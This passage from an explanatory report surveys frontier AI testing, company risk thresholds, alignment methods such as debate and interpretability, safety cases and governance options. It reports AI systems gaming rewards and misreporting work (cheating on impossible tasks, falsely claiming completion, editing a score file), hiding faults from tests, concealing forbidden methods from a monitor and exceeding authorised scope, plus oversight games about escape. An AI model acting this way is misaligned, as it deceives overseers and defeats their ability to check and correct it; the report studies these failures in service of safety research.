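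Good behaviour therefore becomes harder to interpret as monitoring weakens. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because the model might have learned to hide them.

### Three companies, three sets of thresholds

Even if testers agree on what a model can do, companies may disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. The table summarises the thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

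| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | None | "High": removes obstacles to large-scale attacks. "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds | "High": meaningfully helps novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
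| New or far worse weapons | Significantly helps expert-backed teams cause harm far beyond COVID-19 | "Critical": helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job unaided | None |

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold describes how much harm would follow. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not the other's. Harm also depends on who can use the model, so a company could stay below a harm threshold by restricting access without making the model less capable.

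In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI treated the model as "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Its threshold policy did not require it to restrict access to the model, but it did so anyway, so the public was probably no worse protected in this case.

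The biological thresholds are worded more alike, but they're hard to apply. Anthropic wrote in April that it was difficult to be confident whether a model had crossed its lower threshold. It also acknowledged that its upper threshold, read literally, covers "many models already" because they give experts significant help. Anthropic doesn't read it that way and plans to revise the wording.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that many companies compare a new model with existing AI rather than with what people could do without AI. Each model may then seem only slightly more dangerous than the last, even as the total danger becomes intolerable. Many thresholds also don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Bengio and colleagues add that companies differ in how often they test and how large a safety margin they leave below a threshold.

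Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for cyber risk. Any model that completes the 32-step attack even once within a fixed computing budget would need stronger safeguards. An outside auditor could easily check whether a model had met that threshold. They also try to calculate how much harm each form of release would cause, but most of the inputs are their own estimates. For biological risk, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to set a common minimum.

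### Deciding when nobody can rule it out

Companies increasingly treat a model as having crossed a risk threshold without establishing that it has. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, but treated it as "High" as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the same label to Sol for both biological and cyber risk.

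OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest example of how a developer can act before it knows whether a model is dangerous. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber level. It then required its strictest security for work involving the model, and paused a significant number of training and testing jobs that didn't meet the new standard. By the time it released Astra on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, Astra would have spent several more weeks under weaker controls.

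When a company says it "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous, it is describing its evidence rather than the model. The danger may be likely, or it may be remote but impossible to exclude with any finite number of tests. To decide what to do, the company needs at least a rough probability. Safeguards are worth having if they cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss they would prevent. For example, safeguards that cost $100 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss are worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 1%. Companies rarely publish such a probability, so outsiders can't tell how cautious they are being.

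Precaution also has drawbacks. It can keep a model from people who would use it to repair security flaws or develop medicines. And if tests can no longer rule out a danger for any new model, every new model will get the same label, and the label will not help anyone decide which models need the most attention.

### Where testing has worked

Evaluations have been most useful for tracking hacking ability, because a computer can confirm that a model has broken into a practice network. In an independent test by UK AISI, Mythos Preview succeeded six times at the same 32-step exercise that Opus 4.6 had failed in all ten of its attempts. A jump that large is unlikely to be luck, and it gave governments and companies concrete evidence that hacking ability had changed.

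The exact success rates are much less certain. By the formula above, ten failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. The difference between GPT-5.5's two completions and Mythos Preview's six could easily be due to chance. A practice network may also be easier to attack than a real one whose defenders are watching.

Still, a verified success proves that a model has an ability, even if its success rate is unclear. Bad behaviour in tests is similarly useful. UK AISI's simulations showed that attacks like the one in July weren't a fluke of one model, and gave developers examples to study. The most dependable results of evaluations are therefore warnings, and officials can act on them before anyone knows how to prove a model safe.

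### Making tests more dependable

Testers could start by reporting how easily models recognise each test. Li and colleagues built their tool so that evaluators could add this measurement to existing tests with little extra work. A developer can also compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real use, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. The rates were similar for most of the report's safety tests, which suggests that those tests weren't obviously artificial. The report cautions that a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

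*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, rather than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Giving a model a job that someone would really want done might therefore make a test more convincing than inventing a detailed fictional company would.

Researchers also need to know whether their detection methods work, which is difficult when nobody knows what a model is hiding. They can test a method by training a model to behave differently during tests, then checking whether the method exposes the difference. Hua and colleagues trained such a model and found that adjusting its internal activity made it behave during a test as it did with real users, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A behavior that researchers train into a model on purpose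 may be easier to remove than one that arose during ordinary training, so a method that works on such a model may not work on a frontier one.

Better reporting would help too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review in which no developer's model report met a standard set of criteria for chemical and biological tests. If developers published how many attempts they made, which tools they provided and how they treated cheating, outsiders could tell whether two results were comparable. Testers could also use computing time more efficiently. UK AISI has released a tool that keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

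Researchers need more access as well as better tests to answer some questions. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

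## Do researchers know how to keep a superhuman system safe?

Better tests would help developers recognise a dangerous model, but developers also need to know how to build a safe one. Alignment aims to do this by making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Current methods depend on supervisors who can tell good work from bad, which people often couldn't do with a superhuman system's work.

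### When approval stops being a guide

In post-training, developers reward a model for work that its supervisors approve. Suppose a company trains a model to write the software that runs a power grid. The model makes 100 attempts, reviewers read and test each one, and the model earns a reward for every program they accept. Some programs have a flaw that matters only when two rare faults happen together, and no reviewer finds it. The table uses invented numbers to compare an ordinary program with one so complicated that the model seldom gets it right.

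| Out of 100 attempts | Ordinary program | Very complicated program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 50 | 5 |
| Flawed, and reviewers notice | 40 | 85 |
| Flawed, and nobody notices | 10 | 10 |
| Share of accepted programs with a hidden flaw | 17% | 67% |

Training appears to the reviewers to succeed in both cases, because the model learns to avoid every flaw they can see. But on the complicated program, two-thirds of the rewards go to programs with hidden flaws. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because it earns the same reward for a program that only looks correct as for one that is correct, and the former may be easier to write.

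Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to exploit mistakes in how its work is scored. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which models were given impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible.

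Much of alignment research can't be checked against known answers, so someone has to judge, for example, whether an honesty test on a weak model reveals anything about a stronger one. Bowkis and colleagues of UK AISI point out that whole fields of science have misjudged such questions for decades. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. A developer that is wrong about a superhuman system may not get the same chance to correct the mistake, because the first clear evidence could be a catastrophe.

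### Setting models to argue

Scalable oversight is the search for ways in which weaker supervisors, human or AI, can check the work of a more capable system. The best-studied proposal is debate, which works like this in training:

1. A model answers a question.
2. A second copy of the model reads the answer and argues that it is wrong. In some versions, the first copy then replies.
3. A weaker model, or a person, reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is correct.
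4. The first copy earns a reward if the judge accepts the answer, and the second earns one if the judge rejects it.

In a debate, the judge doesn't have to solve the problem alone. A critic of the power-grid program could name the two faults that cause the failure, and the judge could then simulate them. Debate should therefore work as long as it's easier to expose a real flaw than to make up a convincing false one.

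Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested debate training on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A smaller Gemini model judged a larger one, and neither saw the correct answers during training. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and the larger model and its critic each earned a reward equal to their share of the votes. Without a critic, the larger model soon learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained about as reliable as before, and the larger model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

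Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate and 74.7% with it. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the 4.7-point gap. Debate's steadier accuracy during training probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

However, the critics could write at most 150 words. In early trials without a limit, they wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way. They also accept that a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw, which is the kind people most need help to find.

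Debate also fails for some pairs of models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs on programming and logic puzzles without training them. A critic helped the judge in three pairs, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A superhuman critic would presumably meet the first condition easily, but human judges would find it harder to check claims about work they don't understand.

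People may still be better judges than weak AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 participants on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, one of them true. Reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Having one model argue for one side didn't improve accuracy.

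Guessing would have given 50% accuracy, but participants started below that because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the subject. Debate corrected many of the misled people but still left more than four in ten participants with the wrong answer. Groups that combined their votes, giving some more weight than others, reached 65.3%. Training a model requires far more verdicts than people could give, so AI models would have to give most of them. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

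### How the odds fall as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues at MIT tried to measure how much harder oversight becomes as the overseen model gets stronger. They had models play four games in which a "guard" tries to catch or stop an opponent. They measured ability in Elo points, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead gives the stronger player about a 91% chance of winning. The table gives their estimates for a guard overseeing a model 400 points ahead of it in general ability.

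| Game | What the guard must do | Estimated chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate scores highest only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates also allow the guard to work in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then helps check an even stronger one. But every stage has to succeed, and if each of five stages has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is only 59%.

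These percentages are poor forecasts of how well real oversight would work, because Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, used simplified games and measured general ability by a public chatbot ranking. Encouragingly, more capable models were better judges but no more persuasive as debaters in the main debate test. In the code game, however, greater ability helped the attacker more than the guard.

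Oversight also has to succeed repeatedly, because companies keep building new models. If each generation carries an independent chance p of escaping control for good, and a new generation arrives every τ years, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is:

half-life = τ × log(½) / log(1 − p)

If each new generation of models carries a 10% risk of failure and a new one arrives every six months, the chance of avoiding failure falls to half after about 3.3 years. For comparison, the study cites a US standard that a nuclear reactor's core should suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. No one has good evidence of how large the risk would be for a superhuman model, so no one can say whether a developer would meet a standard like that.

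### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability offers evidence that doesn't depend on a model's answers, because researchers study the internal computations that produce them. As a model processes text, its activity at each stage is a long list of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in those numbers that correspond to concepts, then alter a pattern and check whether the answer changes. Without that step, they couldn't tell whether the pattern helped cause the answer or merely accompanied it.

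A July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applies this approach to Claude. According to Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the researchers found, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to use that word later. They could then list the concepts that were active inside the model even when it hadn't written them down.

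In one test, Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" became active before Claude answered 8, and when the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Many parts of the model therefore seem to draw on one shared set of concepts, which the researchers compare to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness.

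The method has already exposed misbehaviour. During checks before the release of Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that recorded the score. The pattern for "manipulation" was active while the model wrote the false values. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, the patterns for "secretly" and "fraud" were active even when its output looked normal.

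A result is harder to interpret when the method finds nothing. Anthropic reports that the shared set contains only a few dozen concepts at any moment, and that more than nine-tenths of Claude's internal activity takes place outside it. When the researchers suppressed the shared set, Claude almost completely lost the ability to reason in several steps but still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A complicated plan would therefore probably leave traces in the shared set, but a harmful habit that Claude had practised often in training might not. The method could also miss an idea that no single word expresses, because it looks for patterns linked to individual words.

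*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) explains the general limit mathematically. If a probe gives different readings for two situations, the model must represent them differently, but identical readings could mean either that the model treats the situations alike or that the probe can't detect the difference. For example, a probe can prove that a model distinguishes tests from real use. To prove that the model does not distinguish them, the probe would have to capture everything in the internal activity it reads.

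Interpretability researchers are cautious about what they can promise. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review whether understanding models makes them safer. They write that it isn't clear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the critical failures that behavioural tests miss, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk. For now, reassuring interpretability results are weak grounds for approving a release, though an alarming result is a good reason to delay one.

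### Training out known faults

Developers can also train a model to avoid faults they already know about. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to find training methods against ten such faults, including deception, flattery, inventing facts, leaking private information, seeking power and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, the agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five public tests without making it noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

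The agents' score was based on the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. For all ten faults, the agents' leading method also helped on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further checks worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and reduced nearly all the faults in simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

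The training changed how the models behaved in new situations, not just their scores on familiar tests. But much of the bad behaviour could remain. In two runs against flattery, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Improvements from training against a single test didn't carry over to others, and Chen and colleagues warn that mitigating one fault can make another worse. They also didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a frontier model would undergo.

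It is also easier to check whether training carries over to a larger model than whether it carries over to work that people can't judge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at designing new ones. To check whether this worked, researchers would have to judge the new designs, but they were relying on the model because they couldn't judge such work reliably. Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about the change from training to real use, since developers can keep training a model on examples from that use.

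### What a safety case would need

A safety case for a superhuman model would have to combine all these kinds of evidence. The table sketches the premises a developer would need to argue that such a model can do research inside the company without a serious risk that it will work against its operators.

| Premise | Best evidence so far | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisors rarely rewarded bad work in training | Debate kept a weak judge reliable on mathematics | Evidence from work that people can't check |
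| Good behaviour carries over to harder tasks | Improvements carried over to new tests and larger models | Evidence from tasks beyond human experts |
| The model behaves in use as it does in tests | Some models that mention being tested behave much as they otherwise would | A way to know when a model has recognised a test |
| Researchers would detect a hidden harmful goal | Internal patterns exposed a goal that researchers had planted | A way to prove that no such goal exists |
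| The pieces of evidence don't share the same mistake | Researchers use several different methods | A reliable way to measure how far their errors overlap |

For present models, the first four premises have some support, and a developer can compensate for weak evidence by limiting what a model may do. All five premises lack the most important evidence when applied to a superhuman model.

When several safety studies are combined, it is easy to overlook the premise that their errors are independent. If ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that misleads every study, the chance is at least one in 20. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a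 developer could become badly overconfident in this way even if each study reported its own uncertainty correctly.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that safety cases should come before frontier training. This requirement would be more demanding than one that applies before release, because there is no finished model to examine. The developer would have to predict the new model's behaviour from earlier ones and argue that it could contain the model if the prediction was wrong. The advantage is that it would also cover models still in training, which rules about release do not.

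OpenAI found a safety problem in GPT-6.1 Astra after training it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company shelved the public release it had planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent with this fault might enter a computer system that its user never asked it to touch. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. It's unclear whether that model would have passed the same tests, so the fault may have been new or OpenAI may only just have noticed it. The tests prevented a risky release, but a failed test doesn't show engineers how to correct the model.

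### Is there a plan?

Some researchers working on this problem say there is no plan yet for keeping a superhuman system safe. Common Dreams quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that researchers weren't clearly on track to find one, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Bowkis and colleagues also call the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem. They report that despite considerable effort, there has been minimal progress on training models to do work that people can't supervise reliably.

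More hopeful researchers don't claim to have a complete solution either. They expect to use each trusted model to help align a slightly more capable successor, so that no single step has to be large. Kenton and colleagues are more optimistic about debate because of their results, and think it is more likely than other remedies to keep working as models improve. Dario Amodei suggested in an interview that training on an ever wider range of tasks, most of which a computer can mark, might also make models good at work that is hard to judge.

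Bowkis and colleagues doubt Amodei's suggestion. Models do well at some tasks without a clear right answer, such as writing, but people can usually tell good writing from bad and so can train a model to produce it. That success is therefore poor evidence of how models will do at work that people can't judge reliably.

The two groups disagree mainly about whether the difficulty will increase gradually. If each generation of models has only slightly worse faults, and researchers can still see them, they have a chance to improve their methods as they go. But if a model learns to hide its faults well, researchers may see fewer problems even as the danger grows. The step-by-step plan is reasonable for the next generation, since developers can often still check a model's work. But almost all the evidence for the plan comes from tasks with known answers, so it doesn't yet justify confidence that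 the plan will work for a system that outperforms every available judge.

### How large is the effort?

Safety research is small compared with AI research as a whole, but estimates of its size are rough. The figure of 1 to 3% of AI publications, mentioned earlier, is more than two years old. It is also an imperfect measure of effort, because much safety work takes place inside companies and some of it never appears in a journal. Barez and colleagues' survey of interpretability, for example, includes work outside the peer-reviewed literature that a count of journal articles would miss.

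Counting people is difficult too. An engineer who stops a chatbot inventing facts improves both its safety and its commercial value, and the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff work on testing as well as alignment. The field also seems young. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people they considered experienced. All had written a paper on one of the faults in the study, but they had worked in AI safety for an average of only two and a half years.

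The available funding comparisons cover all AI research, not safety research specifically. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) cite an estimate that private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power and data. This exaggerates the gap between public and private spending because it compares one small programme with an entire industry. A US commission had called for $32 billion in non-defence AI research funding by the 2026 fiscal year, and the government has provided about a tenth of that. It's unclear how much companies spend on safety. Frazier and Rozenshtein think OpenAI probably devotes a small share of its spending to it, because companies have been moving resources to more profitable work.

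Researchers outside the companies also lack access to the models that matter most. Anthropic has published code for finding active concepts and a demonstration anyone can use, but the demonstration runs on models whose weights are public, so outsiders can't use the method to examine Claude. Engels and colleagues could only instruct models to act deceptively, rather than retrain them to, because the owners of many of the models didn't allow outsiders to do so. Google DeepMind's debate experiment used private training data and a private algorithm, so other researchers can't repeat it exactly.

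Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators employee-like access, which could help outsiders check a company's claims. But this access wouldn't necessarily let a university team run its own experiments on a frontier model. The team would need computing power as well as permission, and the company would have to keep the model's weights secure while the team worked.

### Could AI do the research?

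If there are too few researchers, AI models might do some of the work. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing their AI agents, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with the 28 human researchers. The humans contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

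The comparison gave the agents an advantage. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and kept the best. With that many attempts, part of the best method's score will be due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the study as a direct contest. They propose that people choose the goals and refine the most promising methods, while AI searches for new ones.

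Cost is a strong argument for that arrangement. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the computers used for training, while one person's eight hours would cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, which suggests they needed little help choosing a direction for this kind of problem.

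In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Over about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the early version's score in simulated conversations to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. This is a small-scale example of a weaker model helping to align a stronger one. But the score covers only the ten faults in the study, and people had already chosen those faults and how to measure them.

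The same approach can't fix a fault that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on faults that appear only after an agent has worked for several days, because each experiment would take much longer than the 30 minutes of training in their main study. Capabilities are often easier to measure than safety, so they could improve faster even if AI did both kinds of research.

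A monitoring system also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. In most cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to hide a forbidden method from the system that approved its plans. The monitor may have missed other cases. Opus 4.8 was also the model that approved the agents' code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the agents and their supervisor probably shared any blind spots.

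The main weakness of the plan to have each generation of AI align the next is that a mistake about an early model could affect the assessment of every later one. Developers would trust each new model partly because the previous one had helped to show that it was safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such mistakes could carry forward even if no model tried to sabotage the research. Training rewards models for research that people find convincing, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice. Models can also produce far more research than people have time to review.

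Developers can reduce this dependence by testing AI researchers on problems whose answers people know but the models don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects completed after a model's training data ends, so that the model can't have seen the results. They also suggest giving non-experts tasks that specialists can mark, to see whether AI help leads them to the right conclusion. In another proposed exercise, one team would have an AI agent hide errors in a set of research papers, and a second team would use AI to help find them. The results would let developers estimate how many mistakes their reviewers miss, at least in research that experts can still understand.

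## Should governments act before the science is settled?

Companies may build superhuman AI before researchers know how to keep it safe. Governments would then have to act while experts still disagree. Early rules may target the wrong danger, but if officials wait for proof, they may not have it until a disaster happens. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" in their safety reports.

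### Too early or too late

The evidence dilemma is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, mentioned earlier. David Collingridge, who described it in 1980, was partly worried about dependence on technology. Once a city has built its suburbs around cars, giving up cars is expensive, though still possible. AI may be a harder case because some of the feared harms would be permanent. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct.

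Rules written early often become outdated. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of a 1992 US law on home taping, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own safety policy. Amodei writes that when a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the compliance effort can easily go into ones that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Laws are harder to change than company policies.

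Waiting works badly when something grows exponentially. Winter and Bullock point out that the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power would level off, but the industry kept growing by about 25% a year.

A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a rule would cost society C, and governments would adopt it anyway once the danger was plain. Adopting it early is worthwhile if:

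p × q × e × L > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, L is the loss it would cause, and e is the share of that loss the rule would prevent. And q is the chance that, if the danger is real, the harm arrives before a later rule could take effect.

Suppose a $1 trillion loss has a 5% chance of being real, and a $10 billion rule would prevent half of it. If q is 50%, the left side is $12.5 billion and the right side is $9.5 billion, so governments should act early. If q is only 10%, the left side falls to $2.5 billion and they should wait. The left side is also $2.5 billion if q is 50% but the rule is badly aimed and prevents only 10% of the loss. So people who agree on how bad an AI disaster would be can still disagree about acting now, because they differ on how suddenly it would come or how well officials could aim a rule.

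### Five positions

| Position | Assumption about timing | Assumption about the science | What would prove it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave it to companies and existing law | Companies and courts can respond before the worst happens | Officials know too little to write good rules | A catastrophe that no lawsuit could make good |
| Treat AI as a normal technology | Its effects take decades | Society can defend itself without proof that models are safe | AI attacks that spread faster than defenders can adapt |
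| Build capacity now and decide later | Transformative AI may come within ten years | The risks will become clearer in time to act | A disaster with no clear warning |
| Test models before release | Very powerful AI may come in a year or two | Tests can catch the worst models | A disaster caused by a model that passed, or by one never released |
| Slow or prohibit superintelligence | It may come within a few years | Nobody can yet make it safe, and more time would help | A dependable way to align superhuman AI, or a slowdown that produced no safety progress |

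### Leave it to companies and existing law

The Trump administration comes closest to this position, although it has also arranged voluntary testing and an accord with the companies. Its *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

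Nuclear power is a good example of the harm caution can do. Winter and Bullock, who don't share the laissez-faire view, accept that overregulation arguably made nuclear energy uneconomic, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. By contrast, the US government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks good in hindsight. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer wants the same "permissionless innovation" for AI, with the government enforcing existing laws and helping industry set voluntary standards.

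This approach relies on people being able to repair the damage afterwards. A company can't pay more compensation than it is worth, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent larger losses, and a lawsuit is no use against a permanent loss of control. Defenders of the approach can reply that a badly informed regulator might not prevent the catastrophe either, and would slow down useful AI.

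Winter and Bullock think the case for laissez-faire usually depends on doubting that AI will become very powerful. Hardly anyone who opposed the rules on nuclear power stations would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to the military, governments will regulate it even if libertarians object, and officials who haven't prepared will probably do it harshly and badly. So even people who want few rules have a reason to want competent regulators.

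### Treat AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, rather than as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. In slides of the same title, Narayanan expects transformative effects "over decades". According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the two reject scenarios in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, but don't rule it out later.

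In a more recent essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's dangers could justify blocking releases. They concede that slow adoption does not protect against attackers, who can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do.

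Software security provides a good precedent for waiting. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited most, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

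Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions on AI would last. Controls on nuclear weapons needed inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and they worked as well as they did because enriched uranium is hard to get. The methods for building AI are widely known, and they say that public models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore have to restrict more and more, and one cheaper training method could undo those restrictions. They would rather governments worked on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could help hospitals and schools find their security flaws, and have DNA manufacturers check orders for dangerous sequences. Both measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

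Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers on technology and the environment, similarly uses past environmental alarms to argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the remedies are usually less sweeping than the warnings suggest.

Resilience may be too slow. Nobody can update the human immune system in a day, the way a hospital can update its software, and Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. Resilience also does little about a system that can outthink the people defending against it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have barely started building resilience, because it needs money and cooperation among many agencies. They reply that a restriction that gains a few months is wasted unless somebody uses those months to improve defences.

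That is a strong argument for investing in defences whatever else a government does, but a weaker one against testing models early, and the two don't really use it that way. They place voluntary testing before release low on their scale of extraordinary measures and think it could give defenders time to prepare.

### Build capacity now and decide later

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI call their strategy "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well if necessary. By the calculation above, this preparation places little burden on the industry and makes it less likely that harm will occur before a rule is in place. The strategy is also close to Collingridge's own advice.

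Winter and Bullock start from the possibility that AI will bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or which rules would suit it, but recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. If governments begin only when the danger is unmistakable, they will probably be too late to respond in a measured way. The proposal is "radical" in its budget, since Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is worth paying for when so much is at stake.

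Winter and Bullock also reject the strict precautionary principle, under which nobody may do anything risky without first proving it safe. That rule ignores the harm regulation can do. Some scholars defend it for AI by arguing that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the stakes may be close to infinite on both sides.

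Options are useful only if officials use them in time, and the evidence might never become clear enough to prompt them to act. A model that hid its faults well would give officials little reason to use their new powers. Powers that officials can adapt quickly are also easier to abuse. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing.

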